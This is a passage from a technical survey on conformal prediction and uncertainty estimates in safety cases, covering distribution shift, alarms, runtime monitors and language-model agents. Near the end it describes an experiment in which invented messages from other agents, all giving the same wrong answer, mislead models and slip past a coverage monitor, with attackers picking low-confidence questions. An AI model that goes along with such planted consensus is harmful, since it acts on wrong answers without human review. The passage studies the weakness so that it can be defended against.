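Developers raise the calibration level β until the worst-case coverage is at least 1 − α, then use that β to set the threshold. With ρ = 0.01, a 90% target requires calibrating for 92.6%. A 99.9% target requires calibrating for about 99.992%, which takes at least 12,000 calibration cases instead of 999.

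A ρ of 0.01 also allows less change than it may appear to. If night scenes make up 5% of the calibration data, it allows their share to rise to about 7%, assuming the day scenes and night scenes themselves stay the same. A rise to 30% is a divergence of 1.3, and maintaining 90% coverage under every shift of that size requires calibrating for 99.3%.

*Robust Validation* set ρ to 0.01 in its experiments, about the median size of the shifts the researchers had created. On five of nine datasets, the method kept average coverage above the target where ordinary conformal prediction did not. The measured divergences on those five ranged from 0.02 to 3.65, all above ρ, so the method worked even beyond its guarantee, presumably because few real shifts are the worst possible ones. But a team that has not released its product has no such list of shifts from which to choose ρ.

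Later papers have the same difficulty. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses two limits, one for small changes to every image and one for large changes to a few. On distorted images, its method kept its coverage with larger prediction sets, while ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the distortion grew. The paper concedes that it is not obvious how to choose the size for the chi-squared method, and that users must tune it empirically to some extent.

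*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) objects that *Robust Validation* does not distinguish between a new mix of inputs and a changed relationship between input and answer. Handling the two separately can give smaller prediction sets. Unlabelled data from the new conditions can also help. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) treats the classifier's own answers on such data as provisional labels. Its lower bound on coverage assumes a limit on how far the inputs in each class have moved, so the team must justify a limit that it cannot measure without labels.

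### Adaptive conformal inference

If the true answers become known during operation, the system can adjust its threshold as it goes. In the method of Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, the system uses a working miss rate αₜ at step t in place of the target α. After each prediction it updates this rate:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045 and makes the next set larger. Each success raises the rate by 0.0005.

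The guarantee needs no assumption about the data, and its proof takes three steps:

1. If αₜ falls below 0, the set includes every answer and cannot miss, so the rate goes up again. If αₜ rises above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the rate comes down. No single change is larger than γ, so αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
2. Adding up the updates over T steps gives αₜ₊₁ = α₁ + γ(Tα − number of misses), with t = T.
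3. Rearranging this, the observed miss rate minus α equals the starting rate minus the final rate, divided by γT.

The difference between the starting and final rates is at most max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ. For α₁ = 0.1, γ = 0.005 and T = 10,000, the observed miss rate therefore differs from 10% by at most

(0.9 + 0.005)/(0.005 × 10,000) = 0.905/50 ≈ 0.018.

The limit on excess misses, which are the dangerous kind of error, is tighter than Gibbs and Candès state. Excess misses lower the working rate, which can fall by at most 0.105 from its starting value. The miss rate over 10,000 steps can therefore exceed 10% by at most 0.105/50, or about 0.2 percentage points. Over the first 100 steps, however, the same calculation gives a limit of 31 misses.

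A useless model can satisfy this guarantee. Suppose a classifier gives every possible answer the same nonconformity score, so each set contains either all the answers or none and tells the user nothing about the input. The working rate starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.0005 per step while the first 1,800 sets include everything. It then reaches 1, and the next set is empty. After that, the system repeats a cycle of nine all-inclusive sets and one empty one. After 10,000 steps it has missed 820 times, a rate of 8.2%, which is almost exactly as far from 10% as the bound allows.

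Even with a good model, misses can come in a burst. If conditions suddenly change so much that every set misses, the working rate falls below 0 only after 23 misses in a row, and the sets then include every possible answer. If each true answer arrives 1,000 predictions late, the burst can last more than 1,000 predictions. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore describes coverage averaged over the stream of data as a weaker guarantee than the usual one.

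Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock-price volatility, where the true value is available the next day. They report that it worked well for all 12 stocks. For the four they show in detail, coverage over periods of about two years stayed within the variation expected from independent misses at a 10% rate. With a fixed miss rate, coverage on those four strayed far from the target, as with Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, but they chose these stocks because the fixed rate had clearly failed on them.

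The true distance to a pedestrian is rarely available to a car in time, so the method seems better suited to forecasting than to emergency braking. A related method, described in Sun's (2022) survey *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data*, recalibrates on a sliding window of recent errors. It also needs labels promptly, and its approximate guarantee assumes that the error distribution stays stable and that dependence between errors fades over time.

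### The new assurance deficits

Each correction replaces the assumption of exchangeability with a different one, so it removes one assurance deficit from the safety case but adds another. This can still be worthwhile if evidence for the new assumption is easier to get.

| Correction | New assurance deficit | Evidence that would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal prediction | The relationship between input and answer may have changed. Some inputs in use may have no counterpart in the calibration data. The density ratio may be wrong. | Labelled cases from the new conditions whose errors match those of similar calibration cases; the largest weight, the effective sample size and the share of infinite intervals; a check of the ratio on inputs not used to fit it. |
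| Label-shift reweighting | Inputs within a class may look different. The estimated class proportions may be wrong. | Labelled examples of each class from the new conditions, with scores like those in calibration; a count of the classes in a random sample from operation. |
| Robust conformal prediction | The shift may be larger than the chosen limit. | Measured shifts between past seasons, regions and camera versions, with confidence bounds; an argument that future changes will be no larger; a trigger for recalibration if they are. |
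| Adaptive conformal inference | Labels may arrive late or be wrong. Misses may come in bursts, and sets may be uninformative. | Measured delay and error rate of the labels; records of set sizes and of the longest run of misses; evidence that the system can tolerate such a run. |

Most of this evidence includes labelled cases from the new conditions, which a team can often use to test coverage directly. If a test on 100 independent cases finds no more than four misses, the team can claim at least 90% coverage at 95% confidence. The corrections are therefore most useful when such labels are scarce, or when the conditions keep changing after the test.

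None of these corrections would help the emergency brake in its first snow. The calibration data contain no snow, so the true density ratio is infinite for snowy inputs, and a robust method would have to allow for an infinite divergence. Label-shift reweighting assumes that pedestrians look the same in snow, and adaptive inference requires true distances that the car does not have. The restriction on the application scope has to stay until the team has recorded and labelled drives in snow.

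## Using uncertainty to trigger fallback or human review

When an uncertainty estimate crosses its threshold during operation, the system can raise an alarm or withhold its prediction (abstain), and a fallback takes over. The safety claim then depends on how often the alarm misses a dangerous case, how often it sounds without cause, how much time it leaves for the fallback to act, and whether the fallback is safe.

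Suppose an alarm misses 5% of unsafe situations and comes too late in 10% of the rest, and the fallback fails in 2% of those it reaches in time. The share of unsafe situations without protection is

0.05 + 0.95 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 0.16,

about three times the missed-alarm rate. A safety case that reported only the 5% would leave out most of the remaining risk.

False alarms matter more when danger is rare. If 1 in 1,000 situations is unsafe, and the alarm sounds in 95% of unsafe situations and 1% of safe ones, a million situations produce 950 justified alarms and 9,990 false ones. A driver who learns that more than nine in ten alarms are false may start to ignore them, and the fallback would fail more often.

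If the fallback is a person, the safety case needs that person's error rate on the cases the system refers to them. People may find these cases hard too, so a reviewer's record on ordinary cases is weak evidence. Workload matters too, because a reviewer who has time for 50 scans a day will probably do worse with 200.

### The error rate among accepted cases

If a system acts only on prediction sets with a single answer, the error rate among the accepted cases can exceed the overall miss rate, as in the earlier comparison with uncertainty wrappers. For example, if coverage is 95%, and 60% of the sets have one answer while the rest contain every possible answer, all the misses fall among the single-answer sets, and their error rate is 5/60, or 8.3%.

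Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, prove the general formula for two classes. A set with both answers is never wrong and an empty set always is, so the total miss rate ε is the share of empty sets plus the share of single-answer sets that are wrong. The error rate among single-answer sets is therefore

σ = (ε − P(empty)) / P(single).

If 2% of the sets in the example were empty and 60% still had one answer, σ would be 5%. The empty sets account for some of the misses, and the system can abstain on those.

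The formula is exact for a version of full conformal prediction that breaks ties at random and receives each true answer before making the next prediction. Split conformal prediction guarantees only a maximum miss rate, so the formula gives an upper limit for that method. The formula also gives an upper limit when there are more than two classes, because a set containing two of four possible answers can also miss the true one.

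This limit is still an average over calibration sets. With 1,000 independent calibration cases and a 95% target, the Beta distribution gives a lower bound on coverage of only 93.8% at 95% confidence. The error rate among accepted cases could then be as high as 6.2/60, or 10.3%.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues also give a formula for a fixed calibration set, but it seems to contain an error. They build the sets at a stricter level so that, with the chosen confidence, the actual miss rate is at most ε. They then use the stricter level in the formula's numerator, although their argument supports only ε there. For 1,000 calibration cases, 95% confidence and ε = 5%, the stricter level is 1.1%. If 60% of the resulting sets had one answer and none were empty, the printed formula would limit the error rate to 1.9%, but the argument supports a limit of 8.3%.

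A team can use this result to estimate σ without labels. For n new inputs with e empty sets and s single-answer sets, the estimate is (nε − e)/s. With ε = 5%, 10,000 inputs, 100 empty sets and 6,000 single-answer sets, it is 400/6,000, or 6.7%. But the estimate assumes that the miss rate is still ε. If fog made the model overconfident, more sets would have a single answer and the estimate would fall, even as the true error rate rose.

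The unlabelled counts also cannot give the error rate for one class, such as accepted pedestrians, because nobody knows which empty sets belong to pedestrians. They can give the error rate for groups that depend on the input, such as night scenes. For a claim about pedestrians, a team would do better to fix the threshold, count errors among accepted pedestrians in new labelled data, and calculate a binomial bound.

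Keeping the error rate low may also require a system to abstain often. On a dataset of chemicals, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues trained on 100 cases and predicted 200, and repeated this 100 times. At every setting, at most about 40% of the prediction sets contained exactly one answer, so a system that abstained on all the others would have abstained on at least about 60% of the chemicals.

### Guaranteeing a missed-alarm rate

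A warning system needs a limit on the share of unsafe situations that occur without an alarm. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, obtain one by applying conformal prediction only to the unsafe class:

1. Collect past situations, each with a forecast and what then happened without a warning, and keep those that became unsafe.
2. Calculate a safety score from each forecast, such as the smallest predicted distance to another car.
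3. In a new situation, calculate the same score and raise an alarm unless it is higher than nearly all the scores from step 2.

With M unsafe calibration cases and a setting of ε, the missed-alarm rate is at most ε + 1/(M + 1). This bound follows from the usual rank argument and holds no matter how poor the forecasts are.

The 5% in such a guarantee means something different from the 5% in a coverage guarantee. In the example where one situation in 1,000 is unsafe, if an alarm misses 5% of the unsafe situations, only about 1 in 20,000 situations without an alarm is unsafe. The conformal classifier, whose coverage guarantee also allowed 5% error, was wrong in 8.3% of the cases it accepted.

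The threshold depends only on the unsafe cases, so developers can collect extra ones without affecting the guarantee, as long as these resemble the unsafe situations that arise in use. Luo and colleagues find that about 30 unsafe cases are enough for a 5% limit on the missed-alarm rate. They also prove that if an alarm uses only the order of the scores and must keep its missed-alarm rate to at most ε, its false-alarm rate is at least 1 − (M + 1)ε, where M is the number of unsafe cases. With nine unsafe cases and a 5% limit, such an alarm would sound in at least half of safe situations.

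Thirty calibration cases give only weak support for a missed-alarm rate of 5%. With 30 cases, the method raises an alarm unless the new score exceeds all of them. The missed-alarm rate is then 1/31, or 3.2%, averaged over calibration sets, but a product has only one such set. If the cases are independent and the scores are continuous, there is a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) that the product's actual rate exceeds 5%, and the upper bound at 95% confidence is 9.5%.

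Luo and colleagues argue that a guarantee at a stated confidence level needs far more data, in proportion to 1/ε². By their formula, a 5% limit at 95% confidence takes about 600 unsafe cases, but the formula overstates the number because it uses a loose inequality. If the alarm sounds unless the new score exceeds every calibration score, 59 cases are enough, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. For a safety argument, the additional 29 cases would be well worth collecting.

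They also note that the guarantee limits the probability of a missed alarm in each single situation, but that the misses can be correlated. This matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one imminent collision. It does matter to a company with a large fleet, which is normally the one making the safety case, because one bad threshold or one unusual storm can affect many cars at once.

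Using the alarm makes later calibration harder. Once drivers brake in response to it, many situations that would have become unsafe stay safe, so nobody can tell whether those alarms were justified. Luo and colleagues define the outcome as what happens without a warning, and leave the warning's effect on behaviour to future work. A manufacturer could record calibration data with the alarm running silently, but only where it is acceptable not to warn the driver.

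### Trials in driving, robotics and aviation

In *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020) tested abstention on traffic signs and on a wall-following robot. Their monitor accepts prediction sets with one answer, raises an alarm for sets with several, and reports empty sets separately. Luo and colleagues tested their method on driver alerts and robotic grasping, and Feldman and colleagues tested their warning system for test pilots. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, a paper from Airbus and partners, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) enlarged the boxes that a detector draws around runways.

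| Trial | Test data | Permitted miss rate | Measured miss rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (Boursinos and Koutsoukos) | About 2,660 photographs | 1% | 1.1% | Alarm on 3.5% of signs |
| Robot navigation (Boursinos and Koutsoukos) | About 550 sensor readings | 1% | 0.9% | Alarm on 63% of readings |
| Driver alerts (Luo and colleagues) | Driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, 100 random splits | 6.4% to 7.0% | Within the limit | False alarms in under 1% of safe cases |
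| Grasping (Luo and colleagues) | Half of a set of simulated grasps, 100 random splits | 5% | 5% | False alarms for 11% of successful grasps |
| Flight testing (Feldman and colleagues) | 500 simulated flights | Several limits | Within the limit for four of five scores | False alarms, depending on the score |
| Runway boxes (Zouzou and colleagues) | 20% of a set of 2,315 images | 30% | 23% to 26% | Boxes 11% to 16% larger in length and width |

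In the driving, robotics and flight trials, the test cases came from the same dataset or simulator as the calibration cases. The runway paper does not state clearly which images it used for calibration. Randomly splitting one dataset makes the two parts exchangeable by construction, so a measured miss rate close to the permitted one mainly confirms that the software works and provides almost no evidence about new roads, robots or airports. The driving data would have allowed a harder test, calibrating on data from Boston and testing on data from Singapore.

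The frequency of alarms is more informative, because the theorem does not determine it. In the grasping trial, Luo and colleagues replaced the network's predicted probability of success with random numbers. The missed-alarm rate stayed within its limit, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%. Boursinos and Koutsoukos found a similar contrast on traffic signs, where 3.5% of the signs led to an alarm when they compared images by features the network had learned, but all of them did when they compared raw pixels.

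The large difference in alarms between the traffic sign and robot navigation trials reflects the models' accuracy, which was 96.5% on signs and 86.8% on the robot's actions. The robot asked for help with 63% of its readings, which makes it of little use. Boursinos and Koutsoukos also tried choosing the miss rate so that no set had more than one answer. The robot then never raised an alarm for multiple answers, but its error rate was at least 10.4% with every score they tested.

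They describe a single-answer set as a confident prediction with error rate ε, which overlooks the selection effect. In the robot trial, 0.9% of about 550 readings is five errors. If all five were among the 200 or so readings without an alarm, the error rate there was about 2.4%, with a 95% upper bound of about 5%. This bound assumes the readings are independent, which is doubtful for one robot moving along a wall.

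In their test of driver alerts, Luo and colleagues took one trajectory from each 20-second scene, a sensible way to avoid counting related cases twice. They defined a situation as unsafe if another road user came within a chosen distance, and they weighted distances ahead of the car differently from those to the side. The calibration data contained 50 to 70 unsafe cases. If these cases came from the 105 scenes of the original validation split, as the description suggests, about half or more of the scenes counted as unsafe. The test therefore concerns fairly ordinary closeness in traffic, and its results may not carry over to the rare moments before a collision.

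On a larger dataset from Lyft, they report that the missed-alarm rate varied little between random splits. With the intended rate set at 4%, the variance was 0.0019, which they take as a sign that misses do not cluster. But that is a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than the intended rate itself. Chance alone would produce about this much spread with some 50 unsafe cases in calibration and another 50 in testing. The result does suggest that misses were not strongly correlated, but it also shows that the rate measured on a single split can differ considerably from the intended one.

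**Flight testing.** Feldman and colleagues require a quarter of a second's warning to give the pilot time to act, but a person needs about that long just to react to a simple signal. A safety case would need measurements of how long pilots take to abort the manoeuvre and how quickly the aircraft then recovers. A longer warning would require forecasting further ahead, which would probably cause more false alarms.

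Their guarantee is also an average over simulated aircraft with different parameters, while the pilot flies one real aircraft. In the simulation, the parameters fully determine how the manoeuvre unfolds, so if the pilot's aircraft is among the 5% that a monitor misses, the monitor will miss the danger every time the pilot repeats the manoeuvre.

**Runway detection.** In the landing system that Zouzou and colleagues describe, software crops the image to the detected box and then finds the runway's corners, so a box that cuts off part of the runway can spoil the estimate of the aircraft's position. They use a separate conformal threshold for each of the box's four sides and divide the permitted miss rate equally among them. By the union bound, the probability that any side falls short is at most the total permitted miss rate. This method is conservative when errors on different sides tend to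 occur together, which probably explains why coverage was 74% to 77%, above the required 70%.

Before this correction, the detectors scored above 96 out of 100 on the standard accuracy measure, but only about 1 on a stricter version that requires the box to contain the whole runway. Modestly enlarging the boxes raised the stricter score to between 53 and 57, but even the best version cut off part of the runway in nearly a quarter of cases. The coverage figure applies only to runways that the detector found, because a missed runway has no box to enlarge.

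A stricter target would need much more data. With four thresholds, 99.9% coverage requires at least 3,999 calibration cases, and each case should probably be a runway instead of an image. The LARD dataset that Zouzou and colleagues used has 2,212 synthetic test images, but they show only 79 different runways. The runway study takes its measure of enlargement from a 2023 paper by Andéol and others, which applied conformal boxes to railway signals. The choice of unit matters there too, because a train photographs the same signal many times as it approaches.

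### Monitors of scope, inputs and outputs

An uncertainty estimate is only one kind of runtime monitor. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds by what they are meant to detect, and build one of each for runway detection.

| Monitor | What it detects | Example for landing |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Use outside the specified operating conditions | Compare the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach path |
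| Unusual inputs | Images unlike the training data, although the conditions are permitted | Check brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (a measure of image complexity) against the range in training |
| Model outputs | Signs that the model is making an error | Compare the network's internal values with those from correct detections |

Dario and colleagues classify conformal prediction, ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout as output monitors because they work on the model's output. An uncertainty estimate can therefore replace another output monitor if tests show that it catches errors at least as well, but it cannot replace the other two kinds of monitor.

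The scope monitor uses information that the model does not have. For example, an aircraft may approach too steeply while the runway is clearly visible. The detector may then be confident and correct, even though the landing is outside the conditions for which developers tested the whole system. The monitor can check for this by applying simple rules to data from position and attitude sensors. Engineers can verify these rules more easily than a learned score.

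A scope monitor that checks only position and attitude can miss a foggy image. Dario and colleagues added artificial fog, blur and noise to the images in their experiment but left the flight data unchanged, so the scope monitor could not detect the change. An uncertainty estimate might rise on such images, but calibration on clear images does not guarantee that it will. A rise also does not show whether the image was unusual or the model had trouble with an ordinary one. The distinction matters because fog may call for ending the approach, while trouble with a single ordinary image might justify waiting for the next one.

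Monitoring the inputs is not enough either, because models sometimes handle unusual images correctly and fail on ordinary ones. A good uncertainty estimate is most useful in these cases, but it may still have to be combined with other output monitors. If the detector finds no runway in one image, there may be no box to attach an estimate to. A check that compares successive images could detect that the runway has disappeared.

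Dario and colleagues apply the scope and input monitors before the model runs, and the output monitor afterwards. A team using this arrangement should calibrate the uncertainty threshold on images that have passed the earlier monitors, because the threshold will only be applied to those images in use. Otherwise the calibration data may not represent them. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images in LARD were within the scope that Dario and colleagues specified. If a team calibrated on a similar mix, coverage could look adequate overall but be too low within the scope, or the reverse.

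Each additional monitor also rejects some good cases. If the input monitor rejected the most extreme 1% at each end of its four measurements, it could reject up to 8% of ordinary images before the uncertainty estimate was even applied. The pilot or backup system has to handle all the rejected cases, so the false-alarm claim in the safety case should cover all the monitors together.

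## Coverage and calibration claims for language models and agents

A road-scene classifier chooses from a short list of answers, and a label records which one is correct, but a language model has practically unlimited possible answers, too many for a prediction set to list. Many different answers to a prompt can be acceptable, so someone has to judge whether a particular one is correct. Users also rephrase a question when the first answer disappoints them or move on to new topics, so last month's prompts may not be exchangeable with next month's.

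### Conformal factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, handle the unlimited answers by making a text less specific. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is compatible with more possible truths than a sentence that names the town, so the vaguer sentence plays the role of a larger prediction set. In practice, their method deletes claims:

1. Collect prompts, let the model answer them, and split each answer into separate claims.
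2. Give each claim a score that is higher the more likely the claim seems to be true.
3. Have a judge mark every claim as correct or false.
4. For each answer, record the score of its highest-scoring false claim, or the lowest possible score if it has none. Deleting all claims up to this score would leave only correct ones.
5. Choose the threshold q from the recorded scores by the same rule as in split conformal prediction.
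6. In a new answer, delete every claim that scores q or less, and merge the others into a text.

The usual rank argument applies, with each whole answer treated as one case. With probability at least 1 − α, the highest-scoring false claim in a new answer scores at most q, so the filter removes every false claim.

Suppose an answer contains true claims with scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 and false ones with scores of 0.70 and 0.30. The method records 0.70, the highest score among the false claims. If the threshold from all the calibration answers is 0.82, the method would delete every claim except the first, including two true ones. The highest-scoring false claims in the calibration set determine how much text every user loses.

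A guarantee for whole answers is much stricter than one for single claims. If an answer contains 30 claims and each independently has a 98% chance of being correct, the whole answer has only a 55% chance of being correct.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method in the winter of 2023–24 on GPT-4, a model that is now several generations old. On short biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to 80%, but the method removed about half the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points with a quarter of the claims removed. On mathematics problems, it rose by about the same amount with a tenth removed.

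The results also come from only 50 answers per dataset, which the researchers repeatedly split into halves for calibration and testing. The share of correct answers matched the target on average but varied between splits, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With an 80% target, 25 independent calibration answers support only the claim that at least 67% of answers will be correct, at 95% confidence.

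The guarantee also covers correctness only as the judge labels it. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers. They counted subjective claims as correct and unverifiable ones as false. If a judge overlooked a surviving false claim in 3% of answers, a 90% guarantee would support only 87% once those errors were counted. GPT-4 split the answers into claims and merged the surviving ones, and the proof assumes that merging neither adds nor removes a claim.

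An answer can pass this test without being useful or safe. An empty answer counts as correct, and for one athlete's biography the method left only a suggestion to use a search engine. Deleting a true claim never counts as an error, even if the claim is the warning in instructions for taking a medicine. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) concerns reasoning, where claims build on one another, and describes the score as independent. A correct step may remain after the method has deleted the step that justifies it.

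### Guarantees that depend on the topic

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) reports that filtered answers were correct much less often when they were about subjects likely to be rare in the model's training data. A guarantee of average coverage allows such differences, which here mainly affect users who ask about obscure people.

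Their remedy builds on a method by Gibbs and colleagues that guarantees coverage in several groups at once. For prompts, the groups could be medical specialties or sources of questions. Developers still have to list the groups in advance, which is harder for a general assistant than for a car because the assistant's users keep asking about new subjects.

Cherian and colleagues also try to reduce how much text filtering removes. On medical questions with a 90% target, filtering with one of Mohri and Hashimoto's scores kept an average of 24% of the claims. A learned combination of four scores kept 39%, but this still meant deleting most of the claims.

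Their other approach fixes the amount of text to keep and lets the guarantee vary. It aims to keep at least 70% of the claims and gives each answer a probability that all the remaining claims are correct. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, requiring a 90% guarantee removed nearly all of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. In tests, the probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched well with how often the remaining claims were all correct.

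Labelling each answer with its own probability of containing no false claims is probably less misleading than advertising a single figure for all answers, but an answer labelled 63% still has more than a one-in-three chance of containing a false claim. A system could show such an answer to a doctor who will check it, but the answer would be a poor basis for an automatic decision about a dose.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

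These methods need a score for each claim, which can be obtained from a language model in several ways. One is to use its token probabilities, the probabilities it assigns to the next word or piece of a word. A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence, or sample several answers and count how often a claim recurs. Mohri and Hashimoto sampled five extra answers per prompt and found this last option particularly promising. However, a falsehood that the model repeats in every sample gets the highest possible score, just as the members of an ensemble can all make the same mistake.

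Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, report figures that show how far token probabilities can be from observed frequencies. They tested four open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) on four-option multiple-choice questions from a science exam collection and from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. If a model is calibrated, options to which it assigns a probability below 0.1% are correct less than 0.1% of the time. At most three options per question can have such a low probability, so the correct answer should be among them in fewer than 0.3% of questions.

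| Model | Average probability of the correct answer | Questions whose correct answer got less than 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.557 | 1.7% |
| Gemma-9B | 0.743 | 12.3% |
| Qwen-7B | 0.753 | 13.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.634 | 20.7% |

All four models were badly overconfident in at least some of their answers, and three exceeded the 0.3% limit by a factor of 40 or more. Conformal calibration compensated with a very low threshold. With a 90% target and one threshold for all four models, the prediction set excluded an option only if its probability was below 0.04%. These models are small and older than today's leading ones, so the figures are weak evidence of how well calibrated a frontier model is.

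There is reason to expect post-training to change how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Initial training minimises the cross-entropy loss, a proper scoring rule, and so favours token probabilities that match how often words follow one another in text. A popular misconception can therefore be a very probable continuation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards outputs that people prefer, generally with no term for correct probabilities. Hu and Su's figures come from one stage of each model's training, so they cannot be used to work out how much overconfidence post-training added. A developer could measure this by asking the model the same questions before and after post-training, and would have to repeat the measurement for each new version.

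### Whole tasks as the unit for agents

An agent is a language model that acts in steps, for example by searching files, running code and sending messages. If each step has a miss rate of 1% and the misses are independent, the probability of at least one miss in 100 steps is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If misses are not independent across steps, the figure for single steps barely limits how many tasks could contain a miss. The share could range from 1% of tasks, if the misses were concentrated in as few tasks as possible, to all of them, if the misses were spread as widely as possible.

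*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that separate conformal predictions at each step provide no guarantee for the whole sequence, because the steps depend on one another and the agent's actions change what it encounters next. An agent that misreads a file in step 3 may spend the next 20 steps in a situation that did not occur in any calibration run.

Dividing a task's permitted miss rate among its steps would be valid if each step had its own guarantee, but it requires a lot of calibration data. With a 5% limit per task and 100 steps, each step is allowed 0.05%, and a finite threshold then needs at least 1,999 calibration cases per step. It is better to calibrate on whole tasks. Developers can score each calibration task by the highest nonconformity score of the correct action at any step. A threshold on these task scores limits the probability that at least one prediction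 set in a new task omits the correct action. For a 5% limit, 19 calibration tasks are enough for a finite threshold.

Changing the threshold can change the tasks an agent faces. If the agent asks for help whenever its prediction set contains several actions, a new threshold leads to different requests and different later steps. A team can avoid this problem by fixing the threshold first and then testing the agent on complete new runs. If 59 independent runs produced no failures, they would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%. Ten tasks on the same software project would probably count as fewer than ten independent runs.

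The team also has to define failure and weight each failure by its harm, since a poor search query wastes a few seconds, while deleting a database or paying the wrong account may be irreversible.

### Coverage when other agents take part

Developers sometimes let several language models discuss a question before one of them answers. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) applies conformal prediction to such debates and acknowledges that its guarantee assumes exchangeability and holds only on average over the test distribution. Hu and Su show how much can go wrong when the discussion in use differs from the calibration conditions.

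The researchers calibrated four models on questions that each model answered alone. They then tested the models on the same kinds of questions, accompanied by an invented conversation in which six messages from other agents all gave the same wrong answer. Average coverage fell to 73.9%, against a target of 90%. Coverage was about 94% when the messages all gave the correct answer or disagreed with one another.

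The shared threshold caused part of the variation between models. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage was 61% for Qwen-7B, 72% for Llama-8B, 74% for Mistral-7B and still 90% for Gemma-9B. A developer therefore cannot assume that a result for one model holds for another. In a wider test with six models and seven types of task, average coverage fell to 69.8%.

Hu and Su also averaged the four models' probabilities into one predictor and looked at the questions most exposed to an attack.

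| Questions in which all the other agents gave a wrong answer | Coverage without the messages | Coverage with the messages |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 90.1% | 75.7% |
| The tenth whose correct answers were just probable enough to enter the set | 87.3% | 47.4% |
| The tenth on which the predictor was least confident | 92.2% | 51.9% |

The second row partly follows from how they chose the questions, because any disturbance does the most damage to answers close to the threshold. The third row is more worrying because an attacker can pick those questions from the system's reported confidence, without knowing any correct answers. Coverage on them fell by 40 percentage points, compared with 14 for a randomly chosen tenth. If the attacker manipulates only the chosen tenth, coverage over all questions falls from 90.1% to 86.0%, which a monitor that tracks average coverage might easily miss.

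They then tested a published rule under which the system acts alone when the prediction set contains one answer and otherwise asks a person. On 12.1% of the questions where the messages changed the predictor's first choice from right to wrong, the set contained only the wrong answer, so the system would have acted on it without asking anyone. For Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model tested alone, the share was 71.4%, although this model gave correct answers the highest average probability before the messages appeared.

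The averaged predictor's coverage on questions near the threshold fell further than that of three of the four models. Averaging did not protect it because the models all read the same conversation. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* argues more generally that agreement between agents is informative only if their errors are sufficiently independent. Agents built on the same model, or reading the same messages, can confidently agree on the same mistake.

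Hu and Su argue that weighted conformal prediction cannot help because the questions are the same in calibration and use, so every weight is 1. Their argument assumes that the input excludes the conversation. If the input includes it, the calibration data contain nothing comparable, and a correct weighted method would have to include every option in its prediction set. An attacker can also change the messages after seeing the defence, so there is no fixed distribution to estimate.

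Calibrating on questions with the misleading messages restored 90% coverage. But the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, and the system acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when there was no attack. This fix also assumes the developers know what the attack will look like.

Hu and Su's experiment used invented conversations and multiple-choice questions rather than an attack on a deployed system, but it shows that a coverage claim for an agent has to specify what the agent reads. If the safety case relies on calibration measured without messages from other agents, the presence of such messages in deployment is an assurance deficit.

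### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating the probability of harm before each action instead of guaranteeing coverage. A guardrail would block any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a limit.

Their predictor considers many theories of how the world works and gives each a posterior probability based on the data. Suppose theory A has a posterior probability of 90% and predicts a 0.1% probability of harm, while theory B has a posterior probability of 10% and predicts a 50% probability of harm. The average prediction, weighted by posterior probability, is about 5%, which would be far too low if B were true. The cautious method picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. The products are 0.0009 for A and 0.05 for B, so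 it uses B's figure of 50%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, for independent data from one distribution, their cautious estimate of the probability of harm is eventually at least as high as the true probability. The theorem does not bound the number of observations this takes, so it offers no finite-sample guarantee of the kind conformal prediction provides. It also requires that the true theory is among those considered and has a prior probability above zero.

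A second result allows dependent data, which suits agents better. It considers every theory whose posterior probability is at least α times the combined posterior probability of that theory and all more probable ones, and takes the highest probability of harm that any of them gives. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate is never below the true probability of harm, however long the system runs. But nobody knows the prior probability of the true theory in an open world. The smaller it might be, the smaller α has to be, and a smaller α lets less plausible theories block an action.

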